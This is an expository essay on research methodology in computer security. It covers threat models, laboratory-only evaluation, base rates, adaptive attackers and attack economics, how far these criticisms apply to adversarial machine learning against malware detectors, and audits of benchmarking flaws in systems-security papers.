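# Laboratory-only evaluation and unrealistic threat models in security research, and how far the criticism applies to attacks on machine learning

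## Threat models, laboratory evaluation and adaptive attackers

Computer security research studies how computer systems fail under deliberate attack. Most papers in the field present either an attack or a defence. An attack paper reports making a system misbehave, for instance by getting a malicious program past a virus scanner, and claims that such an attack is possible. A defence paper presents a mechanism that stops or detects attacks and claims that it works, usually with a figure for how often. Security researchers have long criticised how their field arrives at both kinds of claim. The tests often take place only in a laboratory, on data the researchers picked and against an attacker they had to invent. If the data or the attacker barely resembles what a working system meets, the result may be true but misleading.

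Security products use machine learning models to detect malware and intrusions, so papers about those products have the same long-standing testing problems. The models are also targets, and adversarial machine learning studies how to fool them, corrupt them or extract private data from them.

Some of the criticism appears in systematisation of knowledge (SoK) papers, which organise and judge existing work instead of presenting a new attack or defence. The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, one of the field's leading conferences, has accepted such papers since 2010, and the idea grew out of discussions at a workshop in November 2008, according to *Systematizing Systematization of Knowledge*, a website that catalogues them. The organisers wrote in the conference's *Systematization of Knowledge Frequently Asked Questions* that the community "seems to lose memory" of earlier work and produces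 too many incremental results, which some blamed on top venues that favour novelty. The call for papers invited surveys, realistic comparisons of competing approaches, and papers that support or challenge long-held beliefs with evidence. Other conferences adopted the format later, and USENIX Security did so only in 2024.

### The parts of a threat model

A threat model is the set of assumptions a researcher makes about an attacker's goal, knowledge, abilities and limits. For example, an app store might run a malware detector on every Android app that developers upload and reject any app it flags. To build the detector, its makers collected apps, labelled each one harmless or malicious, and trained a model to separate the two groups. The attacker is a criminal with an app that steals banking passwords.

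An attacker's goal determines what counts as success. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, sorts attackers' goals into disrupting the service, causing wrong outputs and leaking private information. The criminal most likely wants a wrong output and has two main ways to get one. In evasion, the criminal changes the input, adding harmless code and innocuous web addresses to the app until the model mistakes it for a game. In poisoning, the criminal tampers with the training, for example by planting apps in the public collections that the model's makers use for examples, so that the next version treats some marker as a sign of harmlessness.

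Membership inference serves the third goal, a leak of information. The criminal wants to know whether a particular app was in the training data, perhaps to find out whether analysts already have a copy of a program that has not yet been used. One clue is that models are often unusually confident on examples from their training data.

Threat models differ in how much the attacker knows about the model. A white-box attacker has the model's internals, as a dishonest employee who copied the file would. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and see outputs, like a developer who uploads an app and waits for the result. NIST places a range of grey-box attackers between these two, who may know the model's architecture but not its parameters, or its parameters but not its training data.

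Fenaux and Kerschbaum (2024), in *SoK: Analyzing Adversarial Examples*, divide an attacker's knowledge more finely, into information about the model, the data, the training procedure and the defence. They also define "knows more" precisely. One source of information dominates another if an efficient procedure can compute everything the second provides from what the first provides. The detector's numerical score dominates its verdict, because an attacker can work out the verdict from the score. But neither the training data nor the scores can be computed from the other alone. An attacker with only the data therefore can't be ranked against one with only the scores, and it can be meaningless to ask which of two threat models is stronger.

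An attacker's abilities are the parts of the system the attacker can access or change. NIST's list includes the training data and its labels, the model's parameters, the source code, the inputs at the time of use, and the query interface. The limits are how many queries the attacker may send, how much time and money the attacker has, and how far the app may change. The changed app must still run and steal passwords. This condition is hard to meet with attack methods from image recognition, which can adjust every pixel slightly. NIST cites two network security studies which found that such methods do not transfer easily to that field because they produce inputs that could not occur.

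### The same experiment with different attackers

Suppose a researcher wants to know how easily the password-stealing app can get past the detector, and starts by assuming the criminal has the model file. If f(x) is the model's verdict on app x, the criminal looks for the smallest change r for which f(x + r) differs from f(x). Using the model's parameters, the criminal can compute how much a small change in each feature of the app would lower its score, make the most useful change, and repeat until the verdict changes. All of this happens on the criminal's own computer, so the store sees nothing until it receives the finished app.

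Without the file, the criminal has only the upload form and has to work by trial and error. If the store returns a score, every upload shows whether the last change helped. If it returns only "accepted" or "rejected", most uploads reveal very little, and the search takes longer.

The cost of an attack can depend on how the attacker gets access to the detector. Suppose, with invented prices, that the search takes 5,000 uploads, that the store closes an account after each rejection, and that a new account costs 25 dollars. The attack then costs about 125,000 dollars, and stealing passwords this way may no longer be profitable. If the same detector also ships inside an antivirus program that the criminal can install at home, those 5,000 queries cost almost nothing, even though the model, the app and the search method are unchanged.

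Even without queries, the criminal can still train a substitute detector, craft an app that evades it, and hope that the app also evades the store's detector. This is called a transfer attack. Alecci, Conti and colleagues (2023), in *Your Attack Is Too DUMB*, argue that experiments on transfer usually make the attack too easy, because attacker and victim train on the same dataset, with the same proportion of each class, and often with the same type of model. They define eight cases, ranging from a match on all three to a match on none. In some 13,000 tests, they found that mismatches made the attacks noticeably less effective.

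Fenaux and Kerschbaum surveyed published attacks and concluded that transfer attacks may be easier than people had thought. This is compatible with the finding of Alecci and colleagues, though the two seem to conflict. Fenaux and Kerschbaum say that attackers make up for not knowing the model by knowing something about the training data or training process, and the harsher cases of Alecci and colleagues remove part of that knowledge. Both works concern image classifiers, where the attacker does not have to keep a program running, so neither provides a success rate that applies to the malware example.

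### Laboratory data and the closed world

A researcher can model the attacker realistically and still test the system in an unrealistic setting. In *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020) list lab-only evaluation as one of ten pitfalls and define it as testing a system solely in a laboratory setting without discussing its practical limitations. They call controlled experiments legitimate, but criticize researchers who stop there and do not mention what the experiment left out.

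Their common example is the closed-world test, in which every input belongs to a class that the researcher chose in advance. A closed-world test of the malware detector might train it on twenty known families and test it on new samples from the same twenty, but the store will eventually receive malware from a family outside that set. Attack papers also use closed-world tests. In website fingerprinting, an eavesdropper uses patterns in a person's encrypted traffic to guess which site they are visiting. The guess is much easier if the person visits only sites on the researcher's list.

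Arp and colleagues showed how much the choice of data can matter by evaluating Drebin, a well-known method for detecting Android malware, on two datasets. The first combined 10,000 harmless apps from Google's store with 1,000 malicious ones from Chinese app markets, which is roughly the mixture a researcher gets by sampling the public collections without regard to origin. In the second, the malware came from Google's store as well. Drebin's recall, the share of malicious apps that it catches, fell from 0.964 on the first dataset to 0.846 on the second, although no adversary was involved. One of the five features that counted most towards "harmless" was the web address of Google's store, so the classifier had partly learned to tell app stores apart instead of detecting malware. Accuracy, the share of all apps that it classified correctly, fell only from 0.994 to 0.980, since harmless apps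 made up most of the test.

### Base rates

Arp and colleagues note that laboratory experiments also usually assume far more malware than users encounter. These experiments therefore overstate the base rate, which is the share of real cases that belong to the class a detector is meant to find.

Let the detector catch 99% of malicious apps and wrongly flag 1% of harmless ones, and let one app in 10,000 be malicious. Among a million apps there are 100 malicious ones, of which the detector catches 99. There are 999,900 harmless ones, of which it flags 9,999. That makes 10,098 alarms, and 99 of them are right, just under 1%. In the form of Bayes' theorem:

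P(malicious | alarm) = (0.0001 × 0.99) / (0.0001 × 0.99 + 0.9999 × 0.01) ≈ 0.0098

Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, worked through the same figures for a medical test before turning to computers. On a dataset like the one in the Drebin experiment, with 1,000 malicious apps and 10,000 harmless ones, the same detector would raise 990 correct alarms and 100 false ones, so 91% of its alarms would be correct, compared with 1% in the store. To make even half of its alarms correct in the store, its makers would have to cut the false-positive rate about a hundredfold, to roughly one in 10,000.

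Axelsson's own example was a small computer installation with a million log records and two intrusions a day, each intrusion leaving traces in ten records. Even a system that detected every intrusion would need a false-alarm rate of about one in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be genuine. At one in 1,000, only about 2% would be genuine, and he expected that nobody would react to the alarms. That expectation is weaker than the arithmetic, because he found no experiments on how many false alarms a security officer tolerates and relied instead on studies of operators in places such as power stations and paper mills.

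Base rates also matter in attack papers, because some attacks are detectors. An eavesdropper trying to identify visitors to one rare website has the same base-rate problem as the app store, and a test in which a large share of the traffic goes to that site exaggerates the danger the eavesdropper poses.

### Static and adaptive attackers

Suppose the store's engineers learn that criminals pad their apps with harmless code. They add a tool that removes any code that never runs, and the detector then examines what is left. To test this defence, they collect last year's padded malware and find that the detector now catches nearly all of it. They have tested against a static attacker, one who uses a fixed method chosen without regard to the defence. An adaptive attacker knows how the defence works and designs the attack to defeat it. Such an attacker could make the padding run once, to no purpose,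 when the app starts. The tool would then leave the padding in place, and the detector would miss the malware again.

An adaptive attacker need not have white-box access. The criminal in the example needs to know that the tool removes dead code, but does not need the detector's parameters. Arp and colleagues nevertheless recommend white-box attacks where possible, in line with Kerckhoffs's principle, the cryptographic rule that a system should stay secure even when the enemy knows how it works. NIST also wants developers to evaluate defences against strong adaptive attacks, and notes that stronger attacks have repeatedly broken published defences that researchers had tested against weak attackers. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026), a review written to guide researchers, still treats an adaptive adversary as necessary for a meaningful evaluation.

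### Two errors under one name

A researcher can show that an attack is possible with one success, and may grant the attacker whatever powers it requires. The result is evidence of danger to the app store only if real criminals have those powers or would find it worthwhile to get them. Otherwise, a reader who takes the success rate as a measure of risk will overestimate the danger. Showing that a defence works requires much more than one failed attack. The next attacker may try something else, so tests that use only a weak or static attacker overstate the protection.

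Critics use "unrealistic threat model", or some near equivalent, both for assuming too weak an attacker and for assuming one who knows too much. Arp and colleagues call a threat model inappropriate when researchers who propose a learning-based security system ignore attacks on the learning itself, and they recommend assuming a more capable attacker. Alecci and colleagues call the settings of transfer experiments "limited and far from reality" because the attacker knows too much, and they recommend assuming one who knows less. So a count of papers with Arp and colleagues' pitfall is not evidence that attack papers assume attackers who know too much.

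Whether the white-box experiment on the malware detector is appropriate depends on the claim it is used to support. NIST says that white-box attacks make "very strong assumptions" and are studied mainly to test a system against the worst case and to evaluate defences. If the store's new defence stops an attacker who has the model file, that is good evidence for the defence. But the same attacker's success against the undefended detector would not show how many criminals could evade it through the upload form.

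The opposite errors are also possible. Engineers who require security against an all-knowing attacker may reject a defence that would have stopped every attacker it actually faced. An attack that fails in a test with a hundred queries may succeed with a million. Readers can distinguish these cases only if the paper states what the attacker knew, and Fenaux and Kerschbaum found this neglected in both attack and defence papers.

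## Arguments about what an attack demonstration can prove

A paper can state exactly what its attacker knew and still leave readers unsure what the attack proves. In *SoK: Science, Security, and the Elusive Goal of Security as a Scientific Pursuit*, Herley and van Oorschot (2017) examined how security researchers support their claims. Governments had spent years promoting a "Science of Security". Herley and van Oorschot compared work in the field with the points of method on which philosophers and working scientists largely agree, and found that security researchers made surprisingly little use of them.

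### Proofs about models and claims about systems

A deductive statement follows from axioms, as Pythagoras' theorem follows from Euclid's axioms, and no observation can overturn it. "All swans are white" is an inductive statement, a generalisation from the swans people have seen, and one black swan refutes it. Deduction gives certainty only about what the axioms already contain, so a theorem alone can't establish that a running computer will resist attack.

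Herley and van Oorschot find that security researchers often write as if a mathematical proof could show that a real system is secure. They quote the cryptographer Victor Shoup, who said of security proofs that "we essentially rule out all possible shortcuts". They reply that the proof is about a mathematical object, while attackers face a real system. One of their examples is SSH, a protocol for logging in to remote machines. Cryptographers proved a variant of SSH secure, and other cryptographers then broke that variant. The proof's model of the attacker left out the different ways real software reports errors. An attacker could send small pieces of encrypted text, watch how the server responded, and recover a little information each time.

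Herley and van Oorschot still think proofs are valuable, because anyone who accepts a proof needs to worry only about whether its assumptions hold.

Similarly, a laboratory experiment may firmly establish that an attacker with certain powers can evade a detector, but repeating it, however many times, adds no evidence that criminals have those powers.

Security researchers have sometimes left such assumptions unchecked for decades. In the late 1970s, Morris and Thompson recommended that passwords include capitals, digits and special characters, assuming that users would then choose something close to a random string. They also recommended storing passwords only in scrambled form, which made it hard to see what users chose. According to Herley and van Oorschot, researchers appear to have made few attempts to check the prediction for about thirty years, while organisations put great effort into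 enforcing the rule. When researchers obtained data on users' choices, they found that the rule did not have the predicted effect.

Herley and van Oorschot follow the economist Milton Friedman, who held that a model should be judged by its predictions, however implausible its assumptions look. Physicists who ignore air resistance predict the fall of a brick well and the fall of a feather badly, and asking whether it is reasonable to assume a vacuum doesn't show which case applies. By this standard, calling white-box access far-fetched is a weak criticism. A better one would identify something the threat model predicts and show that it doesn't happen.

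### Why observation can show insecurity but not security

A successful break-in shows that a system was insecure, but no observation can show that a system is secure, because a break-in may still come later. In *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, Herley (2016) argues that it is therefore impossible to refute a claim that some measure is necessary for security. To do so, someone would have to show that a system without the measure is secure. Herley had used a password of six lowercase letters at a large online retailer for fifteen years without incident, but even that does not refute the claim that such passwords are insecure.

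Some researchers define security by what *can* happen instead of what *will*. Let K be the set of systems in which bad outcomes cannot happen. What cannot happen will not happen, so K lies inside Y:

K ⊂ Y

An attack demonstration shows that a system can be broken, at least if real attackers could obtain the powers the researcher assumed. To claim practical danger is to claim that someone will break the system, which is a stronger statement because a breakable system may never be broken. Herley quotes a popular textbook that moves from the first claim to the second without argument, in the words "the attackers can (and will) use any means they can".

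The same asymmetry affects assumptions about attackers. If the app store's engineers assume that no criminal can obtain the model file, a single theft would prove them wrong, but decades without a theft would not disprove a researcher's assumption that criminals can obtain it. An author who writes that an attacker "could" use some method therefore runs almost no risk of being proved wrong, whereas one incident would refute a sceptic who says that no real attacker will ever use it.

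Herley's main worry is that defences therefore accumulate, because a new attack can justify adding a countermeasure but no observation can justify removing one. For example, using a separate password for every account protects the other accounts when one leaks. But he cites a calculation that doing this for 100 accounts, with passwords of 40 random bits each, means remembering 4,525 random bits, which is about as hard as memorising the first 1,362 places of π.

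Herley states some of the argument's limits. A measure with an unfalsifiable justification may still be useful. A comparison that finds no difference in harm may also mislead. A lifeboat makes no difference to passengers until the ship sinks, and detecting an attack that hits one user in a million per year would take years of data on millions of users. Evasion is also hard to measure because a malicious app that gets past the detector raises no alarm and may leave no record.

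Such a prediction is unfalsifiable partly because it has no time limit. For example, "Criminals will attack this detector with altered apps" can never turn out false. An attack paper could make a falsifiable prediction, such as "Within two years, at least one in a hundred malicious apps sent to this store will contain changes computed to mislead the detector", but it would need evidence about attackers as well as about the model.

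Herley and van Oorschot ask which belief an attack tests, without concluding that researchers should stop publishing attacks. Programmers once assumed that preventing attackers from injecting malicious code also prevented malicious execution. Return-oriented programming, which strings together fragments of a program's own legitimate code, showed that this was wrong and forced people to rethink their defences. Researchers learn much less from an attack on something everybody already believed to be insecure. Showing that an attacker can exploit a given information leak also doesn't settle whether everyone should defend against it, or only some people, or only in some circumstances. An attack paper that doesn't address this, they write, "simply insinuates defensive obligations".

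### When a possible attack does not pay

One way to judge whether a possible attack will happen is to ask what the attacker would earn from it. In *Where Do All the Attacks Go?*, Florêncio and Herley (2011) set out to explain why people with weak passwords and unpatched software are not victims all the time, as they should be if security is only as strong as its weakest link. They cite a survey in which 90% of users shared passwords across accounts, yet estimates suggest that fewer than 5% of users have an account hijacked in a year.

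They trace the puzzle to a threat model in which one attacker concentrates on one victim and tries everything. Two billion people used the internet at the time, and they could not each have had a personal attacker. Florêncio and Herley instead describe a population of attackers who go after a population of users for money and know none of them personally. For an attacker who reaches N users with one method, the expected profit is:

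U = (1 − s) × (p₁G₁ + p₂G₂ + … + p_N G_N) − C(N)

Here pᵢ is the probability that user i succumbs to the attack, Gᵢ is what the attacker gains if that happens, s is the probability that a bank or other service provider stops the fraud anyway, and C(N) is the cost of attacking all N users. The attack is profitable only if U is greater than zero. The attacker has to cover the cost of every attempt, including the failures, so a method that works well on one victim can lose money when used on a million. For example, knowing the name of someone's dog may occasionally give an attacker access to a bank account, but learning the names of a million users' dogs costs far more than the information is worth.

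The criminal with the password-stealing app faces this condition too. All the numbers here are invented. Suppose that the app, once past the detector, reaches 20,000 phones before the store removes it. On 2% of them it captures a bank password worth 200 dollars, and banks block 70% of the thefts. Then:

(1 − 0.7) × 20,000 × 0.02 × 200 = 24,000 dollars

In the earlier example, the search costs 125,000 dollars if the criminal has to probe the detector through the store's upload form. The criminal would then lose 101,000 dollars, and would need to reach about 104,000 phones to break even. With a copy of the detector at home, the criminal would have total costs of 4,000 dollars and make a profit of 20,000. In both cases a researcher could truthfully report that the attack succeeds.

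Even a profitable attack may go unused, because attackers choose the method that pays best. If the criminal could earn 30,000 dollars from fake emails with the same effort, he or she would not use the altered app. Florêncio and Herley add that costs differ between attackers, which may be why several methods of stealing the same thing coexist.

Attackers have to find victims worth attacking. Herley's *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale* treats this as a detection problem with a low base rate. If one target in 10,000 is profitable and the attacker needs one attempt in 20 to succeed, the attacker must find a visible feature that is about 500 times more common among profitable targets than among the rest. The attacker then has to turn access into money. Banks can reverse most transfers, so thieves need accomplices to pass the money on in a form that nobody can reverse. Herley cites an estimate that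 a network of hijacked computers responsible for a third of the world's spam in 2010 earned its owners only about $2.7 million.

An attacker whose method needs work on each victim has to be even more selective, skipping most people to look for the few who are worth the effort. Fewer than 2% of people in the US have above-average wealth, as Herley notes in *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, so an attacker who needs above-average gains does better to ignore nearly everyone.

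This is a good explanation of why much possible harm doesn't occur, but Florêncio and Herley built the model to fit a pattern they had already observed, and the formula doesn't include measured costs for any particular attack. Even 5% of two billion users would be 100 million people a year. Florêncio and Herley also say that the model excludes attackers who want revenge or fame, and those who pursue one chosen target over a long period. A spy agency may be willing to pay 125,000 dollars to get one program onto one official's phone. Researchers studying such an attacker can ignore the profit condition, but they should then identify the attacker and not cite losses from ordinary crime as motivation for the work.

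### Intrusion detectors that stayed in the laboratory

Defence papers can also report real successes that have little effect outside the laboratory. In *Outside the Closed World*, Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson (2010) discussed detectors that learn normal network traffic patterns and flag anything unusual. Researchers had published many of these detectors and reported good results, but network operators rarely used them.

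Sommer and Paxson thought intrusion detection was an unusually hard task for machine learning. The methods are good at recognising things that resemble their training examples, but an intrusion detector of this kind has to pick out activity unlike anything it was trained on. Its mistakes also matter more than in many other applications. A customer can ignore a bad recommendation from an online bookshop, but a false alarm takes up an analyst's time and a missed intrusion may do serious damage. Network traffic varies so much from hour to hour that unusual events are common and mostly harmless, so an analyst still has to work out whether the event behind an alarm is an attack. Researchers also had little realistic data to test on, since real traffic is full of private information, and many of them relied on a simulated dataset from the late 1990s.

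Paxson returned to these points in the slides of a plenary talk. He asked whether an approach would "actually make a difference" in operation, and he counted it as a pitfall when researchers can't explain why their detector gets cases *right*. Such an explanation matters because, as the Drebin experiment shows, a detector can score well by recognising which app store a program came from.

Sommer and Paxson also considered whether attackers would learn to evade these detectors. They argued that evasion takes effort, time and expertise, while most attackers don't pick their victims and exploit whatever weak sites they find. They therefore considered the risk of evasion small in many environments and advised researchers to deal with the other problems first. This argument is close to Florêncio and Herley's economic argument and has the same exception for targeted attacks.

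They based the argument in their 2010 paper on experience with operating networks, not on a count of deployments. Security companies have since put machine learning into many products. The paper is better evidence that a good laboratory score doesn't guarantee a usable detector than that such detectors don't get used.

### Who needs an imperceptible change?

The best-known attacks on machine learning change an image so slightly that a person sees no difference, while the classifier sees a different object. Researchers usually define "slightly" with a mathematical limit. A common one is that no pixel may change by more than a small amount ε:

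|rⱼ| ≤ ε for every pixel j

Here rⱼ is the change to pixel j. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), Justin Gilmer and colleagues asked which real attacker would have to obey this rule. They examined the situations mentioned in the many papers on defences against such changes that gave security as their motivation, along with others of their own.

One popular example is a stop sign altered so that a self-driving car fails to recognise it, but an attacker could cover the sign or knock it over instead. A thief who wants to unlock a stolen phone through its face recognition can show the camera anything, since nobody else is looking. Someone who streams a sports match illegally has to keep it watchable, but people watching for free will accept a cropped picture or a coloured border. A spammer has to preserve the message and a malware author has to preserve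 the program's function, but both can change everything else.

Limiting pixel changes makes sense only if somebody would notice a larger change and act on it. In most of these cases nobody has the original to compare with, and often the attacker chose the original. Gilmer and colleagues wrote that they could not find a compelling example in which the attacker needed the altered version to be indistinguishable from the original to people.

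They also pointed out an easier method that does not require computing changes to a picture. Image classifiers make mistakes on ordinary pictures, so an attacker who can choose the picture can keep trying until one fools the model. Some defences against tiny changes make a classifier less accurate on ordinary pictures, which would make this attack easier.

Gilmer and colleagues searched for scenarios by reasoning about them, so one good counterexample would weaken their conclusion. The case of an artist who wants to post pictures online but stop a model from learning from them comes close to being one, because the pictures should look unspoiled to human visitors. Still, a paper that claims a practical danger ought to describe a case like this, and Gilmer and colleagues complained that many papers did not.

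### Kerckhoffs's principle and the worst case

Researchers who assume powerful attackers have good arguments, the oldest of which is Kerckhoffs's principle, stated by Auguste Kerckhoffs in 1883 for military ciphers. Under this principle, only the key should be secret, because an army can change a key quickly but can't invent a new cipher every time the enemy captures a codebook.

This applies fairly well to machine learning. Many employees may handle a model, and companies ship copies inside their products. If a model is stolen, replacing it means training a new one, which the thief's methods may still fool. In these respects a model's parameters are more like the cipher than the key, so its makers should not rely on keeping them secret.

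Another argument for worst-case analysis is that defenders have to commit to a design before attackers respond to it. Records of past attacks show how criminals dealt with the old design, but criminals may change their methods as soon as the new one arrives. A defence that withstands an attacker who knows everything about it also withstands attackers who know less and have no extra capabilities, so the defender doesn't have to guess what criminals will learn.

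Kerckhoffs's principle does not make a white-box attack evidence of danger. It tells designers not to rely on keeping a system's design secret, but it does not estimate how often attackers obtain that design. A paper that breaks an undefended detector using the model file shows that the detector's security depended partly on the model being secret. Whether the model will stay secret depends on the company that keeps it.

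Preparing for the worst case can also waste money and effort. Herley (2016), in a manuscript version of *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, calls the rule that one must defend against every attack "appropriate in high-assurance settings" but unsuitable for financially motivated crime against billions of users. Herley also distinguishes one-time costs from recurring ones. If cryptographers insist on a stronger method than necessary, most of the waste is in the initial work of analysing and implementing it. If a store's detector rejects more harmless apps to resist an attacker who never comes, the harm to developers continues every day.

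Worst-case reasoning supports research on imperceptible changes less than it seems to. If a real attacker could make all the small changes being tested, a classifier that fails on them also fails on changes the attacker could make, so testing small changes is a fair way to show that a defence does not work. But a classifier that withstands every small change may still fail on the attacker's other options, such as covering the stop sign or cropping the video. An analysis that leaves those out has not considered the worst case. For malware, some small changes may not be available to the attacker, since the changed program still has to run.

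### Attacks that become cheaper

An attack that fails the profit condition now may meet it later, because costs fall. Herley and van Oorschot mention an example, though to make a different point. Paul Kocher showed that an attacker could learn secret keys by timing a computer's calculations. Brumley and Boneh later used the idea to recover a web server's private keys over a local network, although the attack had seemed to require close access to the machine.

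Criminals also copy each other, so the first one pays to develop a method and the rest may pay very little. In the invented example, the altered app becomes profitable once the cost falls from 125,000 dollars to below 24,000, about a fifth of the original, and one person sharing a working tool could lower it that far. Replacing a weak defence may take years, so a defender who waits for the attack to become profitable will start too late. If the cost fell to zero, the profit condition would no longer rule out anything. Herley doubts that this ever happens, and argues that if spam were free to send, it would drown out all other traffic.

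Of the arguments for laboratory attacks, the argument that they will become cheaper can best support a claim of practical danger, but it needs more than the observation that technology improves. Other crimes become cheaper at the same time, and an attacker who can automate the altered app can probably automate fake emails too. The argument must therefore show that the new method will become cheaper relative to its rivals, or that defenders will block the rivals and leave it as the best remaining option. A researcher could make a testable forecast by estimating the present cost, identifying which part of it is falling, and naming a price at which criminals should be expected to switch.

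Evidence on how criminals respond to cheaper software is still thin. netwars' *The Sutton effect*, a report from a workshop on the economics of information security, mentions language models sold for scams and deepfakes for as little as 30 dollars a month. It also describes a study by Ben Collier, Jack Hughes and Daniel Thomas of the early effects of AI-written code on the cybercrime business, which found little change so far. The account is brief and second-hand, the result is early, and the tools change quickly, so the finding should not reassure anyone for long. Still, the result suggests that criminals may take time to change what they do, even when a cheaper tool is available.

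### Small changes without an attacker

Researchers can also study tiny changes to images without claiming that anyone will use them. People had reason to expect that a classifier which recognised nearly every picture in a test would treat two almost identical pictures alike. The discovery that it often doesn't refuted that expectation, and would have been just as important if nobody had wanted to attack a classifier. It raises questions about what the classifier has learned and when its accuracy on a test can be trusted. Gilmer and colleagues accepted this reason for the research, but wanted authors to state it when it was theirs, and to describe a plausible attacker if they claimed a security motivation.

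This defence justifies the research but doesn't support a claim of danger, and it justifies some papers more than others. By Herley and van Oorschot's standard, the first demonstration tested a widely held belief, while another attack on an undefended image classifier confirms what researchers already expect. An attack on a published defence can still refute a claim made for that defence. *Guarantees in Security* (2024) draws on the philosophers Karl Popper and Imre Lakatos to propose that security claims in general should develop through counterexamples, as scientific theories and mathematical theorems do. The attacker in a counterexample can be entirely artificial, as long as the original claim covered such an attacker.

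Readers could more easily judge what an attack demonstration proves if authors stated which belief or claim their experiment was meant to test. Herley and van Oorschot recommend something similar, but they also report that the organisers of one workshop spent three years trying to make authors state their hypotheses explicitly. The effort had almost no effect, because enforcing the rule would have left the workshop without papers.

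## Audits of systems-security papers

The organisers of that workshop saw only the papers submitted to it. To find out how common a methodological mistake is across a field, researchers draw up a list of flaws, choose a sample of published papers, and check each paper against the list. Such audits of work on software defences, malware experiments and automated bug-finding have found flaws in most of the papers checked. Few of those flaws concern the attacker, so the counts are only weak evidence of how common unrealistic threat models are.

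### What defences cost

Systems-security defences protect software such as operating systems and browsers, and nearly all of them slow it down. Van der Kouwe, Heiser and colleagues (2019), in *SoK: Benchmarking Flaws in Systems Security*, point out that engineers with an unlimited performance budget could already build systems that resist common threats. Much research therefore tries to keep a defence's overhead low, meaning the extra time, memory or other resources it uses. Researchers measure overhead by running standard workloads, called benchmarks, with and without the defence. An overhead figure that is too low makes an impractical defence look usable. It can also keep better work from being published, because later papers are compared with a result that nobody achieved.

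In 2010 Gernot Heiser published a web page of "benchmarking crimes" for operating systems researchers. He and his colleagues later adapted it to security, listing 22 flaws in six groups: selective choice of workloads, mishandled results, unsuitable workloads, unfair comparisons, missing measurements and missing information. They then searched the 2010 and 2015 proceedings of four leading conferences and took every paper on defences that modify existing software, protect it while it runs in production, and are likely to slow it down. This gave them 16 papers from 2010 and 34 from 2015.

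Two people independently marked each paper on each flaw as correct, flawed, underspecified (too little detail to tell) or not applicable. They disagreed about 8 of the 50 papers, mostly over the extent of a flaw that both had spotted. They relied only on the papers and did not contact the authors, roughly as a conference reviewer would.

The average paper had 5.0 flaws, counting underspecified cases, and only one paper had none. An average of 1.7 flaws per paper were high-impact, which van der Kouwe and colleagues defined as almost always threatening the usefulness of an evaluation. Some flaws cannot occur in some papers, so they also counted pairs of a paper and a flaw that could occur in it. In 2010, 77 of the 255 pairs (30%) were flawed or underspecified, compared with 179 of 596 (30%) in 2015.

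The table shows how many papers had some of these flaws, out of those to which each flaw applied. It leaves out underspecified cases.

| Flaw | 2010 | 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| No indication of how much the results vary | 13 of 16 | 25 of 34 |
| Parts of a benchmark suite dropped without good reason | 4 of 9 | 24 of 33 |
| Loss of throughput treated as overhead | 6 of 13 | 10 of 30 |
| Wrong kind of average | 0 of 5 | 12 of 24 |
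| Some claimed contributions not evaluated | 6 of 16 | 0 of 34 |
| Error rates not tested | 3 of 5 | 3 of 14 |
| Simplified or simulated system | 2 of 16 | 3 of 34 |

Dropping parts of a suite matters because a defence's overhead varies so much between programs. Eighteen of the papers used SPEC CPU, a standard set of programs that keep a processor busy, and the highest overhead on any program was often at least ten times the lowest. Four papers left out some of the programs without saying so and still reported an overall figure.

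### Two ways to get an overhead figure wrong

Throughput is the amount of work a system completes in a given time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a web server receives 1,000 requests a second and spends 10% of its processor's time answering them, or 0.1 milliseconds per request. A defence doubles the work, so the processor is now busy 20% of the time. The server still answers 1,000 requests a second, and a researcher who looks only at throughput will report no overhead. The true increase in processor time is 100%, which becomes visible when the server is fully loaded:

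without the defence: 1 second / 0.1 milliseconds = 10,000 requests per second

with the defence: 1 second / 0.2 milliseconds = 5,000 requests per second

At the original load, the defence could make each request take ten times as much processor time before throughput began to fall. Researchers can avoid the mistake by sending enough requests to keep the processor fully busy, or by reporting processor load with throughput. Van der Kouwe and colleagues believe every case they found probably understates the overhead, but the papers did not contain the data to work out by how much.

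The mistake with averages is less obvious. Suppose defence A runs one program in 10 seconds and another in 20, while defence B needs 20 seconds for the first and 10 for the second. Relative to B, A's running times are 0.5 and 2, and their ordinary (arithmetic) mean is 1.25, so A looks 25% slower. But relative to A, B's times are 2 and 0.5, and now B looks 25% slower. The geometric mean avoids this contradiction. For n ratios it is:

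G = (r₁ × r₂ × … × rₙ)^(1/n)

Here G = √(0.5 × 2) = 1 whichever defence is the baseline, so the two come out equal.

Van der Kouwe and colleagues could recalculate the average for eight papers that had used the arithmetic mean instead of the correct geometric mean. The two means differed by less than 1% in four papers and by between 2% and 16% in three. In the eighth, the arithmetic mean was more than twice the geometric mean. The arithmetic mean of unequal ratios is always higher than the geometric mean, so these papers had overstated the overhead of their own defences.

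### Little about attackers

Van der Kouwe and colleagues focused on performance because, they write, security is much harder to measure without bias. In *Benchmarking Flaws Undermine Security Research*, a magazine version of the audit, they ask others to study how well researchers measure the effectiveness of defences, and to look at less prestigious conferences and other areas of systems security. They did not audit attack papers, and their list does not cover what a threat model assumes about an attacker's knowledge. A defence paper could pass on all 22 points even if it tested the defence only against a static attacker.

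The flaw closest to lab-only evaluation is benchmarking a simplified or simulated system, which appeared in 5 of the 50 papers audited. Two of the five reported performance measured unnecessarily inside a virtual machine, and the other three left out operations that the defence would have to perform in real use. The other 45 papers may still report only laboratory tests, since running the benchmarks on a real computer is enough to avoid this flaw.

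A few of the findings do concern protection. Nineteen papers described defences that could mistake harmless behaviour for an attack or the reverse, and six of them didn't report how often this happened. Four papers, all from 2010, didn't test whether the defence secured programs. Five tested their defence on known vulnerabilities that weren't chosen systematically, and may have ended up with ones it handled well. These omissions could lead readers to overestimate protection, but nobody reran the tests to check.

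### Malware run in the laboratory

Rossow, Dietrich and colleagues (2012), in *Prudent Practices for Designing Malware Experiments*, came closer to the question of realism. In their own work on malware detection, they had noticed that methods that did well in the laboratory could do much worse outside it. They audited 36 papers from 2006 to 2011 based on running malicious programs in a controlled environment and recording their behaviour, often to build or test a detector. The sample included all 14 relevant papers from the leading conferences and 22 chosen arbitrarily from less prestigious venues. Two reviewers read every paper, and a third settled disagreements. They gave papers the benefit of the doubt in unclear cases.

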